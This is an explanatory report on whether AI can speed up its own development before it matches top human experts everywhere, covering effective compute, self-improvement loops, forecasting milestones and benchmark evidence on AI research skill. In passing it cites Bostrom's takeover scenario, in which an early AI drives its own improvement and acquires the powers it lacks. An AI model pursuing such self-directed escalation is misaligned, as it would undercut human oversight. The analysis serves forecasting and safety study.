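# Can AI reach strong capability gains by improving itself before it matches top human experts at everything?

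## What counts as self-improvement, and what would matching top experts at everything mean?

Self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement, means using AI systems to make better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". It was hypothetical for decades, but part of it is now routine. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

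Those systems far outdo human experts at some tasks and fall below them at others, a pattern that many writers call "jaggedness". So it is an open question whether the feedback from AI to AI research can become powerful while abilities are still uneven, or only once an AI matches top experts at everything. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by the terms, which are hard to understand without some idea of how developers build these systems.

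### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has an enormous number of weights. A training procedure sets them automatically by running the network on examples, measuring its errors and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce them. Most leading models share a basic design, or architecture, called the transformer. It uses a mechanism called "attention" to pick out the parts of the input that matter most for the part being processed.

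The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers train the network on a large, varied collection of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any task. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the base model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A program can do the scoring when the answer is checkable, as with a sum or a piece of code that has to pass tests. Checkable tasks are important for self-improvement because a model can produce the attempts and a program can grade them without human involvement.

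Running the finished model, which is called inference, also uses computing power. "Reasoning" models use much more of it because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The same weights can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much computing power the user uses for inference. Developers also wrap the model in software, called scaffolding or a harness, that provides tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer to run code on. A model that plans and uses such tools to pursue a goal is an agent. When people talk about an AI doing research, they nearly always mean this whole system, and a developer or an AI can improve any part of it.

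### Compute, software and effective compute

AI progress has come from compute (computing power), algorithms and data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year up to 2025, and training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year.

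Software progress means the gains that would remain if hardware were frozen. Chan and colleagues include better data, algorithms and code, along with better ways of running the research itself. Effective compute measures hardware and software progress together by multiplying the compute used in training by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest runs in 2025. A year later it trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and its researchers have meanwhile halved the compute needed for any given result. An equally good model would have required 10 × 10²⁶ operations with the previous year's methods. Effective compute has therefore risen tenfold, fivefold from hardware and twofold from software. With frozen hardware, the company would still have had the twofold gain.

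Tenfold a year is about the actual recent rate, going by *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years, algorithms contributed a gain of more than 10,000-fold and raw compute a gain of 10-million-fold.

The measure is convenient but somewhat shaky. Judging whether new software reaches "the same" capability with less compute requires choosing a test of capability, and a different test may give a different answer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose milestones appear below, conceded this in August 2026 and added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". Hardware and software progress also aren't fully separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that some efficiency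 gains appear only as the amount of compute grows.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the amount of research labour that a stock of chips can supply when it runs AI researchers. This sense concerns inference, whereas the usual one concerns training. The difference matters because a company must divide a limited number of chips between training the next model, running copies of the current one and testing ideas in experiments, and a shortage in any of these may hold up the others.

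### The loops through which AI can improve AI

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines self-improvement about as broadly as possible. The definition covers both an AI that edits its own files and one that helps build an entirely new system. It applies whether people do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode or fizzle out.

This broad definition fits how companies work. Engineers use a model to write training code or analyse experiments, and the benefit appears in the next model. A model seldom becomes more capable by changing itself. "Self" therefore refers to the line of systems, each of which helps make the next. A narrower definition that counted only an AI that rewrites itself would leave out most of what is happening.

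The loops differ enormously in how long one round takes. In the shortest, an agent rewrites its scaffolding, such as its instructions or tools, and can start using the new version within seconds, or after some hours if it tests the change carefully. But the model's weights stay the same. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a fixed model is very unlikely to take off by repeatedly redesigning its scaffold, because the easy improvements would soon run out.

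Changing an existing model's weights takes longer. An AI can write practice problems, write programs to grade the answers, and set up further reinforcement learning using both. This still requires a training run, though usually a smaller one than pretraining.

Improving pretraining is even slower. An AI might find a way to reach the same capability with less compute, so that the next model arrives sooner, or to get a more capable model from the same compute. Either way, the benefit appears only after a model is trained, and Chan and colleagues say current training runs can take three months or more. They say that repeatedly post-training one model might avoid this delay, but that nobody knows how much it can improve the model.

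Hardware is the slowest to improve. AI can help design better chips for existing factories, but manufacturing and construction take years. A new manufacturing process can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a successor to EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on today's chips.

This spread explains why most of the recent literature concentrates on software. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists, without building a new factory. But the quickest loop isn't necessarily the most important. Rewriting a scaffold takes seconds but affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, while a better pretraining method takes months to produce results and can then raise every ability that depends on the base model. The time one round takes, called the generation time,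 also limits how explosive the process can become.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

Discussions of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human experts, used to rely on the term "artificial general intelligence". Writers have defined it in so many ways that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, mostly replaces it with five milestones. Each has a short definition and a more exact test. The tests are based on how the future AI would perform if it were placed in the present day, so the standard stays fixed as the world changes.

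| Milestone | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding | With 5% of the company's compute, the AI alone keeps the work going as fast as human coders without AI would |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | It can do all AI research without people | It qualifies as an Automated Coder and, with 1% of the compute, has the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the best one |
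| Superintelligent AI Researcher | It stands far above the best human researcher | Its lead over the company's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Expert parity (the project's term is "TED-AI", for top-human-expert-dominating AI) | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
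| Superintelligence | It is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In 95% of those jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

Research taste, in the second row, means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The AI Futures Project separates it from coding because the two speed up research in different ways. Faster coding lets a company set up experiments sooner, while better taste helps it get more out of each one. Taste matters more once a shortage of chips limits how many experiments the company can run.

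The first milestone is easier to reach than its name suggests. It compares a company that has only AI coders with one that has only human coders. An AI with uneven abilities could pass, even if the best engineers were still better at certain jobs and a mixed team would do better than either company.

The "twice the lead" tests use standard deviations, the usual unit for how far a person is from the middle of a group. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is nine above it. No human has been nine standard deviations above the median researcher, so nobody can check the scale that far out. The definition gives forecasters a number to put in a model, but I would not treat that number as a precise measurement.

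"Everything" here means cognitive work, so an AI could reach expert parity without being able to clean a kitchen. "Virtually all" and "95%" also leave room for some exceptions. To pass the test, the AI only has to be able to do any tenth of the jobs at a time, using half of the AI-relevant compute in the United States. The test looks weaker than the definition, because many remote jobs don't require a top expert. An AI might automate nearly all of them while the best specialists in some fields remained ahead. The rest of this report uses the stricter definition, which requires one system to be at least as good as the top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

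The table puts automated AI research before expert parity, but that order isn't a result of the model. The model simulates progress in coding and research taste, not in law or medicine. It converts ability at AI research into general ability by a step that the AI Futures Project calls "very rough", and the length of the gap between the two milestones depends on that conversion.

The definitions settle part of the order. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also match them at AI research, unless AI research is among the few exceptions or the AI requires too much compute to run on 1% of a company's supply. Expert parity is therefore unlikely to come much before fully automated AI research. But the definitions allow both to arrive together in the same system. That could happen if first-rate research taste required abilities that current systems may lack, such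 as learning continually on the job or learning from few examples. There would then be no period in which AI research was fully automated while human experts were still ahead elsewhere. One of the project's forecasters considers the lack of these two abilities the most plausible limits of current systems, but is unsure that AI research needs either one in order to speed up dramatically. The definitions alone don't establish that automated research comes first, or at least how far ahead it would be, so that needs a separate argument.

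Acceleration could also begin before the second milestone. AI could greatly speed up research while people still choose the directions, or it could take over research entirely and still trail experts in other fields. Either would be a strong gain before AI matches top experts at everything, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### How large a gain counts as strong

"Strong capability gains" here means that overall AI progress runs at a large multiple of its earlier pace for long enough to matter. At ten times the earlier pace, a year's progress takes about five weeks. This is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion, in which advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less.

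A single improvement, even a big one, is different because it raises the level of capability without changing the pace of progress. In the earlier example, the company's effective compute grows tenfold a year. If an AI finds a trick that doubles the efficiency of training, and progress then continues at the old rate, the company gets about three and a half months ahead of where it would have been and stays that far ahead.

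It also matters whether the speedup is in software progress or in overall progress. Suppose AI makes that company's software progress ten times faster while its chip supply still grows fivefold a year. Software efficiency now doubles ten times a year, a gain of about a thousandfold. On the usual logarithmic scale, overall progress is about 3.7 times faster than before, so what used to take a year takes some 14 weeks. That is still a very large change, but a reader who saw only "ten times faster" would have expected five weeks.

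The baseline can also change. Davidson and Houlden measure speed-ups in software progress against the years 2020 to 2024, when AI contributed little to research. A comparison with 2026 would start from a pace that already includes some help from AI. The AI Futures Project used to assume that current progress equalled what people alone would have achieved, but dropped that assumption in August 2026 because it had become "increasingly false".

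None of this requires progress to keep accelerating. A steady tenfold pace would deliver a decade's progress every year, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats that as dangerous even without further acceleration. Tadepalli uses "software-driven intelligence explosion" more strictly, for an acceleration that sustains itself with compute and human labour held fixed, so a steady tenfold pace wouldn't qualify. An even stricter standard is growth without limit, which in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a definite date. Hardly anyone expects that of a real system, and an argument against it doesn't count against a tenfold pace.

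Rapid progress doesn't have to improve every ability at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that even with unlimited effective compute, current designs and training methods might not succeed at work whose quality no program can reliably score. A company could make several years' worth of progress, measured in effective compute, in a few months and still have a system that trails the best people in some fields.

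## Why might self-improvement begin before AI is good at everything?

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), the oldest statement of the idea of self-improving AI, imagines a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. On a quick reading, this means self-improvement can't begin until AI matches human experts at everything, or even far surpasses them.

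### What Good's argument needs

In Good's argument, the word "all" serves only to ensure that machine design is among the things the machine does better than people. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the machine's skill at law or poetry. A machine that far surpassed every human at designing machines, but was mediocre at everything else, could still design a better machine.

In *The Singularity* (2016), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an argument for self-improvement in which every step depends on the ability to design machines. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Because people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

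For the chain to continue, though, "more intelligent" has to include being better than the last machine at designing machines. A successor that was better only at translation would end the chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about present systems: improving one component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research.

Good also compared his machine with individual people, whereas AI companies employ thousands of researchers. A machine that outdid any one of them might not outdo all of them together, but a company can run many copies of a program. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence estimated that if a future model were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company could expand a research staff of hundreds into tens of millions. Chan and colleagues estimated that one leading developer's present compute could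 run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as today's systems. Both calculations assume expert ability at AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also starts from that ability, with a threshold of AI that can fully automate AI development. None of the three requires the AI to match top experts in other fields, such as law.

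### Less than human, but enough

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, went further and argued that the designer might not need to match human designers. He called Good's condition sufficient "but far more than necessary". His evidence was natural selection, which has no foresight and can't write a computer science paper, yet produced human intelligence by mutation, recombination and selection. This took a brute-force search through something like 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms, on the estimate he cites. Human engineers examine far fewer designs and choose them far more intelligently.

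Yudkowsky thought an AI could succeed at improving itself with abilities somewhere between those of evolution and a human computer scientist. It might make cruder improvements than the scientist would, but many more of them, while searching more efficiently than evolution. It would also have an advantage over both, because it could use each improvement in its next round of searching. The brains that evolution produced never helped plan further changes to DNA.

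The example shows that a process can produce general intelligence without having it. It doesn't show that a half-skilled designer could do so with a practical amount of compute, and Yudkowsky also set out the possibility that it couldn't. Someone could repeatedly run an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster, on its own code without ever getting an intelligence explosion. He also noted that new programs were always reaching new combinations of search and intelligence, and none had set off an intelligence explosion. He therefore put the chance of the next one doing so at well below 50%, but thought it much more likely that one eventually would, over some number of decades.

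Yudkowsky's more lasting contribution was to ask how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible. The equivalent number for a pile of uranium is *k*, the average number of further neutrons each neutron causes. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The first working pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research. In its model, progress becomes self-amplifying when a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research than the rising difficulty takes away. This point isn't tied to a particular level of intelligence, and an AI with very uneven abilities could reach it.

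### Crossover and gradual delegation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related threshold "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, quotes his definition: beyond this point, a system's own actions contribute more to its further improvement than other people's work on it does. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as effort divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, gives a simple version:

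*dI/dt* = (α*I* + β) / *R*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, α*I* is the effort the system contributes, β is everyone else's effort and *R* is recalcitrance. Crossover is the point where α*I* equals β. If *R* stays constant, progress at crossover is twice as fast as it would be with everyone else's effort alone. It is already 25% faster when the system contributes a quarter as much as everyone else. The feedback is present from the start, though weak at first, and the rate of progress does not jump at crossover.

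The equation doesn't refer to human-level ability. Bostrom's own illustration puts crossover after the human level, but his AI takeover scenario allows for gaps in the AI's abilities. *Superintelligence 8*, another guide in the series, summarizes the scenario: an early AI becomes the main source of its own improvement and then perhaps develops the powers it still lacks.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2023 piece in Planned Obsolescence, *AIs accelerating AI research*, describes a series of handovers with no threshold that AI must reach first. Researchers delegate what they usefully can to current models, which makes the next generation somewhat easier to build. That generation can handle harder and more varied tasks, so researchers delegate more and get a bigger boost. If nothing blocks the process, AI eventually does all the work, but by then it may have been speeding up research for years.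 Cotra criticises a two-phase picture, which Good's paragraph tends to suggest, in which people do all the AI research until they build a superintelligence that then does all of it. The evidence was anecdotal when she wrote this. She knew of a researcher who had put off coding tasks for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

On this view, self-improvement begins with the first useful delegated task, which could be trivial. The reading-group guide to crossover gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to help with a large share of the work before the feedback has much effect.

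### The argument in four steps

Put together, these writers supply most of an argument that AI could speed up its own development while its abilities are uneven:

1. AI research draws on a limited set of skills.
2. AI is likely to become strong at those skills early.
3. An AI that can do part of the research speeds it up, and the speed-up grows as the AI takes over more.
4. Developers, or the AI itself, can use the faster research to fix what the AI still does badly.

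The first three steps are enough for AI research to accelerate before AI matches top human experts at everything. The last step is needed for that acceleration to improve AI's abilities in other fields. Without it, a company might build AI systems that kept getting better at AI research but stayed poor at medicine or law.

The four steps rest on a difference between what expert parity requires and what faster research requires. An AI that falls short of top human experts at even one skill hasn't reached parity, however good it is at the rest (leaving aside the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows). The speed of research depends on a smaller set of skills, those that research uses, and on how they combine.

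A toy example shows what this difference can and can't do. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real system.

| Skill | AI's score (top human expert = 1) | Does AI research use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 2 | Yes |
| Running experiments | 2 | Yes |
| Research taste | 0.5 | Yes |
| Clinical judgement | 0.8 | No |
| Negotiation | 0.4 | No |

This AI is far from expert parity, because its negotiation score is 0.4. How fast it does research depends on whether strong skills can make up for weak ones. Suppose they can, and the pace is the geometric mean of the four research scores. Their product is 8, so the AI would do research at about 1.7 times the pace of top experts, which is the fourth root of 8. If people supplied the research taste, that score would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the pace would rise to 2.

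Now suppose strong skills can't make up for weak ones, so the lowest research score sets the pace. Working alone, the AI is half as fast as the experts because its taste score is 0.5. If people supply the taste, it works as fast as they do, but its superb coding adds no further speed. Research could still accelerate before the AI matches experts at everything. If its taste improved from 0.5 to 2, research would run at twice the experts' pace even with negotiation still at 0.4.

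The argument fails if AI research requires the AI's weakest skill and nothing can substitute for it. Suppose research taste is the last of the six skills to reach expert level. The AI then can't surpass experts at research until it surpasses them in taste, and by that time it has matched them at everything else. It would fully automate research at the same time as it reached expert parity, and its other strengths wouldn't have sped up research before then.

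Real research presumably falls between the two rules. Even under the generous rule, large accelerations are hard to reach. If people still supplied the taste, a tenfold pace would require the other three scores to average about 22.

### Is AI research really a narrow skill?

The best evidence that improving AI doesn't require expertise in every field is that hardly any AI researchers are also top experts in tax law or cardiology, yet they have built the whole field of AI. Even Benthall, who rejects Bostrom's conclusion, agrees that an intelligence explosion needs only the abilities that bear on increasing intelligence. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) briefly lists abilities that now make self-improvement seem plausible, including programming, mathematics, research, tool use and working coherently for long periods.

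"Research" is one item on that list, but it covers several abilities. A human researcher who knows no cardiology can still learn from a conversation, notice an odd result, or drop an unpromising project. Those abilities may depend on a general intelligence that current systems have only in part. If so, the list is short only because "research" includes most of what those systems are missing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a similar sceptical view that the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff are research taste and the choice of problems, and that current systems lack both. That is close to the failing case in the toy example.

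AI's lack of continual learning and data efficiency (the ability to learn from a few examples) raises the same worry. Research seems to need both, because it keeps producing situations nobody has seen before, and an important experiment may be too expensive to run more than a few times.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project forecaster who singled out these two limits, suggested ways around them in December 2025. A company that deploys a great many agents can train on all their experience, which might make up for how little the model learns from each case. Instead of learning continually, agents could keep and consult very large collections of files, while the company regularly updated the weights and quickly built new training environments for whatever the agents were bad at. Kokotajlo thought it quite plausible that much larger versions of the systems available then, trained on far longer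 and more varied tasks, could automate all or nearly all of AI research this way.

This is a claim about substitution, so it addresses the case in which the argument fails. It works best for lessons that recur. If a thousand agents run into similar failures while training models, they produce plenty of examples. But when only one costly experiment has ever shown a surprising result, the agents have no other examples to pool, and somebody has to understand the result from that one. Written notes help only if the model can use them well, and each update to the weights adds to the generation time. Kokotajlo says only that these measures "might" compensate, so I think the objection still matters but isn't decisive.

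### Why AI research might come early

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. The work is mainly digital, so an agent can do it without a robot or a laboratory. It has many clear measures of success, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. Automating it would give an AI company a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know this work better than any other because they do it themselves, and they hold unmatched data on how their staff do it. To automate hospital medicine, they would have to get both the expertise and the data from somebody else.

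Only some parts of AI research have clear measures of success. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but it can't readily check whether a research direction deserves a year of work. Reinforcement learning is hardest to apply where success is hardest to score, so AI might take over coding quickly and then stall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a similar possibility, that self-improvement might fizzle out fairly soon because developers can't scale up feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality required.

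The arguments from money and familiarity also apply to research taste, however. AI companies can record which experiments their researchers chose and how they turned out, which is roughly the data a model would need to practise choosing experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, AI is already better than human experts in some situations at predicting which ideas will work. The case for early strength is good for coding and running experiments, where AI has largely become strong already, but early strength in research taste is still a forecast.

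### Why other tools did not set off an explosion

For decades, computers have helped engineers design computers, and search engines help the people who build search engines. The economist Robin Hanson has asked why the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't apply equally to these tools. His example was Douglas Engelbart's plan for a set of computer tools that would rapidly improve itself. If such tools produced only steady growth, partial automation by AI might do the same.

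Cotra addresses the same worry in a footnote to her Planned Obsolescence essay. She expected language models to bring bigger and broader productivity gains than earlier tools, and those gains to keep growing massively with each jump in scale. Breadth matters most here because it determines how far the gains can grow. Google's staff spend half a per cent of their working time searching, so no improvement to search could save more than that. But a model that writes code can go on to debug, plan experiments and read the results, so the share of the work it affects can keep rising.

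Whether AI will take on a large enough share of research tasks is an empirical question, and the tasks left to people limit the overall gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show a sustained process, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. The weaker claim that AI assistance is speeding up some research is reasonable to accept. *From AGI to ASI* says that weak loops, with people still involved, are arguably already running. The theoretical objections to self-improvement mostly concern systems that must work without people or outside data. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* points out, none of them limits what AI could achieve under human direction.

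### From better research to everything else

*Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's classic version of the last step, in which an AI that was strong at AI research but poor at dealing with people could use its research ability to develop social skills. Kokotajlo similarly expects that once AI has greatly accelerated research, the new methods needed for continual learning and data efficiency will soon follow.

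Benthall objects that an AI could improve itself only so far by rewriting its own code. He treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction and lists four ways a system could predict better. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, or faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it could get better data, which it has to collect from the world.

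Benthall's argument is weak against self-improvement at AI companies, because the companies get chips and data from outside and Benthall doesn't show that present systems are near the limits. It is stronger against the hope that faster AI research will fix every other weakness. A company can get data for AI research by running experiments on its own chips, but it can't find out that way which treatment helps a patient. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction and say that progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. A company's AI could therefore improve very quickly at coding, mathematics and AI research, but much more slowly at work that requires results from outside a computer. Better methods might still let an AI learn more from existing outside data, and Kokotajlo expects such gains in data efficiency.

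If the last step holds, the uneven period might not last long after AI takes over AI research completely. Cotra guessed in 2023 that AI would make people fully obsolete less than a year later. On her account, most of the period when AI speeds up research but is still worse than experts at many things would come earlier, while people still do part of the work.

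## How good is AI at AI research now, and where is it weak?

How much AI research people still have to do depends on how AI compares with experts at each skill involved. OpenAI divides the work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's researchers gave agents more of this work between January and August 2026, but agents still rarely did high-level planning. This may be because agents plan badly, or only because researchers like to choose their own directions. Tests that give people and AI the same task help show which explanation is right, but most of these tests cover coding.

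### Coding and optimisation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures coding ability with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

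*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length *t* at which the agent has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 0.8.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

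When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the time-horizon measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By spring 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR could only put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

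METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons on these tasks of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Horizons grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months, which is about five doublings, or one every four months. The newer doubling time therefore fits the longer record reasonably well, even though the tasks have changed.

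The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But people differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as that spread would make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

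Agents have also finished some much larger programming jobs. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR (2026) reported that agents could complete some such tasks that would take people weeks. However, the agent can compare its version's behaviour with the original's, which is an unusually helpful guide that someone building a new research tool doesn't have.

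Optimisation work often has a clear score but no natural end, so task length is a poor measure of it. METR therefore proposed an "expenditure horizon", which compares what agents and people cost as further gains get harder to find. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, as its example. The Decoder pointed out that the study covers only AI working alone, while researchers normally use AI as a tool.

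### Success on a company's own tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Part of the argument is that the tasks are contrived, which METR largely concedes. A program scores every task, none involves other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. Research at an AI company differs from the benchmark tasks in all these ways.

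Data from inside a company partly avoid this problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives estimated success rates for agents on tasks from the company's own research. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
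|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend and counts against Witkin's stronger claim, but it is still only about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR found. The 80% horizon, in the last row, barely grew. That result is a long extrapolation from two points and deserves little weight by itself, but Naam reached a similar one from OpenAI's fuller data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam put the 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and at about nine minutes for similar data from Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

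Some of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, as a freelance contractor would be. An expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, according to an estimate that Naam cites. That could account for most of a twelvefold gap at 50% success, but not for a 33-fold gap at 80%. A more likely cause of the rest is that agents still fail too many short, ordinary tasks. They can now finish much longer tasks about half the time, but they haven't become much more dependable on short ones.

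OpenAI's success rates may misstate progress because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed as the models improved. The rates understate progress if researchers started delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running and serving models. They handled 72% of technical questions and 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The low rate for building environments is particularly relevant to self-improvement because one of the quicker loops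 depends on AI building new training environments for its successors.

### Training models

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, was an early direct comparison of AI agents and human experts at machine-learning engineering. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making chip-level code run faster, and METR lists 71 attempts by human experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents of that generation improved quickly and then stalled, while people kept learning from what they had tried.

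*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task much closer to building a successor. Each agent got a small base model, one high-end chip and ten hours to post-train the model to do well on a given benchmark. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions the original developers had post-trained. The developers had much more than ten hours and one chip, so this doesn't show that a human expert would have beaten the agents under the same limits.

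An agent did better than Google's developers on one narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's small Gemma 3 4B model to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent only had to raise that one score, while Google had to make the model good at many things, as would any company that wants a better general model. The agents in this test were several generations behind those of late 2026, so the averages are probably out of date.

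### Research taste

Coding tests measure little of an AI's research taste, which would delay full automation if it were the last skill to reach expert level. At least one kind of taste now looks less likely to be that last skill than it did a year ago.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) was an early test of whether AI can predict which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on past results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On ideas about language processing, this system picked the better idea 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. On the full test set it was right 77% of the time, while standard models without the extra training did no better than guessing.

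The experts did no better than chance, so they didn't set a high bar. If experts can't tell from a description which of two ideas will work, some of what people call taste must consist of other skills, perhaps noticing early that an experiment is going wrong or designing a small one that answers the question.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well people and models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a fast programmer had no advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts.

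Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was smooth, the best model at the start was about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts, and models overtook those attempts around the middle of 2026. Efficiency gains like these matter most to a company that is short of chips for experiments.

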